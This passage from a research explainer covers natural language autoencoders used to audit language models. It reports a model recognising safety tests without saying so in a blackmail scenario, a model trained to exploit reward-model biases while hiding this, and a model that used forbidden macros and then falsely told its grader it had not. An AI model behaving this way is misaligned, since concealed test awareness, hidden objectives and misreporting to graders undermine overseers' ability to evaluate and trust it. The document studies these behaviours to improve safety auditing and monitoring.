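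A successful edit does not show that the original activation contained what the explanation attributed to it. Suppose the verbalizer explains the greyhound activation as "a whippet race in Leeds", but the activation encodes no venue. A researcher who changes "Leeds" to "Bristol" and steers with the difference might well get a story set in Bristol, even though the claim about Leeds had no basis in the activation.

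Other evidence makes this less likely for the rhyme. Earlier research had found the same plan in Haiku 3.5 by a different method, and the steering acted only at the line break, several words before the ending that it changed. For the reward experiment, it would help to apply the same vector at tokens where the explanations do not mention a reward. If it works equally well there, its success is weak evidence for the explanation. A second useful control would be to delete the claim about the reward without replacing it with a penalty. If deletion alone restored the odd numbers, the inserted idea of a penalty could not be the cause.

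Šekrst and Geld propose making edit-and-steer a routine check on clauses that say what an activation does. If changing a clause doesn't change the reconstruction, a reader should treat the clause as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. Software could do this for a sample of clauses, which would be a better test than the reconstruction score. But the Leeds example would pass, so the check needs the controls above before it can support a claim about the activation.

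### Explanations that mention a test

Some of the claims that matter most to auditors predict no particular behaviour. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning did not suggest that the scenario was artificial. The explanations of its activations included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

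If a model recognises a safety test without saying so, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the explanations change when that belief should change.

To measure test awareness, the researchers explained the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens of the model's response in each transcript, and a language model graded each explanation. A transcript counted as aware if any of its 50 explanations referred to a test. The grader had to distinguish these references from descriptions of the task. For example, "Consistent with swebench task format" counted because it names a coding benchmark, but a description of the model analysing code did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations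 by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent.

They then tried three manipulations on Opus 4.6.

| Manipulation | Expected effect on awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | Higher in tests | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and 4% or less in ordinary use |
| Steer towards or away from evaluation awareness | Up or down accordingly | As expected on all six tests |
| Rewrite test prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Lower or equal on all 11 tests |

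#### The results in detail

In the first comparison, 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool counted as showing awareness of a test, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On seven of the ten tests with rates above 5 percent, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The rates Anthropic gives include 26 percent for problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16 percent for a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1 percent for claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to share.

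To steer the model, the researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and its activations on a matched prompt, then added this difference at every layer while the model answered. The measure rose and fell as expected, even on exam-style benchmarks where the model never mentioned a test. On nine separate safety tests, they steered the model away from awareness by increasing amounts. The model had shown almost no awareness on six of them, and on the other three its awareness fell steadily.

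For the realism edits, Claude rewrote the users' messages and left the system prompts unchanged. For example, it turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Several of the differences were small enough to be noise, partly because some rates were already close to zero.

The rates have no absolute meaning, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, because counting a transcript as aware if any of 50 explanations mentions a test is an arbitrary rule. Suppose that each explanation independently had a 0.6 percent chance of mentioning one. The share of transcripts that count as aware would be

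$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^{50} \approx 0.26$$

which happens to match the figure for SWE-bench Verified. With 500 tokens per transcript instead of 50, the same model would score 95 percent. Real mentions probably cluster, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the measure is good for comparing conditions and bad for estimating how suspicious a model is.

The measure can also miss awareness that the model states in writing. In the blackmail test, the model's responses expressed suspicion of a test more often than the explanations did. The written suspicion took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens usually did not include it. Even the explanations of neighbouring tokens did not mention a test.

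#### What moved

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they object that none of the manipulations shows that this state is a belief. A state that encoded how artificial a prompt seemed, or whether it had the format of a benchmark, would change in the same way.

This objection applies especially to the comparison with real use and the realism edits, because in both the text itself differs between conditions. A language model that read only the transcripts would probably also flag benchmark questions more often than ordinary conversations. The verbalizer may be doing the same, by recovering enough of the text to recognise SWE-bench from its own knowledge.

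Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so its effects are harder to explain by the format of the text. When the researchers steer towards awareness of being tested, however, the verbalizer may only be repeating an idea they just inserted. Steering away from awareness is more informative because it removes mentions that were there before. Those mentions evidently depended on something in the activations that resembles the effect of telling the model about a test. This is closer to a belief than a benchmark's format is, though a prompt about testing could also make a model represent its situation as artificial.

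Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation would take less compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer explanations because a model that rereads the whole transcript may draw conclusions it had not drawn while answering, and because a deceptive model may lie. They speculate that a verbalizer given only one activation is less able to draw new conclusions. A linear probe might also avoid both problems.

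### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Researchers can avoid the problem of unobservable beliefs by training a model to have a secret and checking whether an auditor finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had built for this kind of test. Its secret concerns *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training and can have biases that the language model learns to exploit.

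The builders first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford University paper, which lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The builders then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to go beyond listing the model's odd habits and find their common cause, which is that the model has learned that these habits exploit errors in reward models.

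The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose because it had no knowledge of the published game. It could always talk to the target and, depending on the version of the experiment, could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the target's training data. The researchers trained the NLA and the sparse autoencoder on generic text that excluded the documents about the Oxford paper, because earlier auditors had succeeded with sparse autoencoders only when the autoencoders were trained on those documents.

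| Training data that the auditor could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining documents only | No gain, since search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | More wins | No reliable gain |

In a typical successful audit without access to training data, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then read explanations across the reply. Some explanations, most often those at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected this behaviour to the target's other habits.

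Surprisingly, auditors searching only the pretraining documents did better than those searching all the data, although both had access to the Oxford documents. With all the data, the auditor assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and spent its time there. With only the pretraining documents, it soon searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper.

When the auditor had no training data, the NLA raised its win rate by a large relative amount, but the auditor still lost at least 85 percent of the time. Failing to find a hidden objective this way is therefore weak evidence that there is none. The NLA also did not help the auditor find significantly more of the individual habits. Every game used a model with a hidden objective, so the results do not show how often an auditor with an NLA would report one in a model that has none.

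The grading may have helped the NLA a little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an earlier marking scheme because they thought it undervalued evidence from the model's internals. They adjusted the scheme until it matched their verdicts on 22 reports, then froze it. The same change could have helped the sparse autoencoder too, but it did not.

#### Where the answer came from

The NLA started as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so its verbalizer had also learned about the Oxford paper. Li and colleagues showed that a verbalizer can attribute facts it has learned to a model that never learned them. The references to reward-model bias could therefore come from the verbalizer's weights rather than the activations. This may not matter to an auditor, since the target has the same knowledge and anyone auditing a suspect model could build the NLA in the same way. But finding the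 hidden objective does not establish that the explanations faithfully translate the activations. Running this verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help determine where the references come from.

The difference in results between layers is some evidence that the explanations depend on the activations. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but never reward models themselves, and the earlier research had not found the feature at that layer. If the verbalizers were only repeating what they had learned in training, the layer should have made less difference.

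Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually place their NLAs two thirds of the way through the model, where they would have missed the secret. An auditor who does not know what to look for cannot know which layer to read. Mentions of the secret also spiked halfway through the NLA's training, for reasons the researchers do not understand, so when training stops could also affect what an auditor sees.

### Agreement with other tools

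Sparse autoencoder features were often too broad to confirm a specific claim in an explanation. *Attribution graphs* can be more informative because they estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a case from the safety audit of Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to use a tool to calculate a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model replied 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out the answer while reading the question and used that result instead of the tool's.

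The attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends in 91" were active across the original question, and they contributed more to the final answer than a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's output. The explanations had also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpreted this as the model registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. The graph can't show which interpretation is correct.

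Training data provided an even more independent check on the Russian reply to an English prompt. The explanations had mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", which suggests that the word did not prompt the switch. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations referred to the language the model would switch to long before it switched, and almost never to other foreign languages.

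The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the replies in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them. This is a strong test of the hypothesis the explanations suggested, because the search could easily have found none and the verbalizer had no influence on the result. It tests the individual explanations less directly.

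### Reading the difference between two models

Edit-and-steer assumes that the difference between two texts corresponds to a meaningful difference between two vectors. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite direction by combining activations and giving the result to a verbalizer. They used the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models.

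Their first test was arithmetic with analogies. Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy, so the activation for "France", minus the one for "Paris", plus the one for "Rome", should give something like "Italy":

$$h_{\text{France}} - h_{\text{Paris}} + h_{\text{Rome}} \approx h_{\text{Italy}}$$

Over about 30,000 such combinations, the explanations named the missing word 80 to 87 percent of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. Even where the activation for the third word alone never led to the answer, the combined vector did so 77 to 82 percent of the time, so the verbalizers were not just naming a word they associate with the third one, such as Italy for Rome. Verbalizers therefore respond to directions in activation space in a way that fits the meanings of the words, at least for single words at the token where they occur. At later tokens, the results for the smaller models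 depended more on the third word.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then subtracted an original model's activation from that of a fine-tuned copy on the same prompt. The difference should contain what the fine-tuning added. For each of the four models, they used 20 copies, each fine-tuned to play Taboo with a different secret word, and gave them only neutral prompts. For most copies, explanations of the difference included the secret word.

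The verbalizers had never trained on the Taboo players and so could not have learned their secrets, which avoids the main doubt about the hidden-objective audit. The researchers also counted how often the explanations for each copy named the other copies' words. Most words rarely appeared this way, but "book" and to some extent "song" turned up for every copy, so their apparent recovery means little.

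The best tokens to read were usually those before the user's message. Their activations don't depend on what the user asks, so an auditor could find the secret without designing a revealing prompt or having the model generate any text.

A broader trait was harder to recover. Three other copies had been trained on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, which can make a model behave badly in general. An agent had to work out the aim of the training from each tool's output, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5.

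| Evidence available to the agent | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens, which combines several simpler methods | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Conversation with both models | 1.80 |

The explanations tended to begin with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article, and to mention the subject of the training only in passing. Because the description of the format recurred across explanations, the agent mistook it for the main finding.

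An NLA also has to work on models it was not trained on. After the smaller models were lightly fine-tuned, reconstruction stayed about as good as before or improved, but it fell significantly for every Taboo copy of Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model. The original NLA became unusable on a version of Qwen2.5-7B with heavy additional training on code.

Further training on differences, with a bonus for naming the right word, helped one of the two models tested much more than the other. On seven secret words kept out of training, the share of explanations that named the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.9 to 10.0 percent for Gemma-3-12B. For Qwen2.5-7B, mentions of the wrong secret words mostly stayed below 2 percent.

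### Use at Anthropic

By May 2026, Anthropic had used NLAs in pre-release safety audits of two models, Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one of Mythos Preview's training tasks, the instructions forbade macros, which are small reusable pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line saying it had not. The NLA explanations described the line as a way to mislead the grader, but the model's own text contained no such reasoning. Anthropic tried to confirm such findings by other methods before fully trusting them. It considered NLAs too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

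Anthropic's reliance on interpretability has since grown. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift from fully explaining how networks work towards research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so monitors that read only a model's text may miss more. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations. Another reason is that Anthropic now has to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by models on real people and systems, and needs to know what led a model to act as it did.
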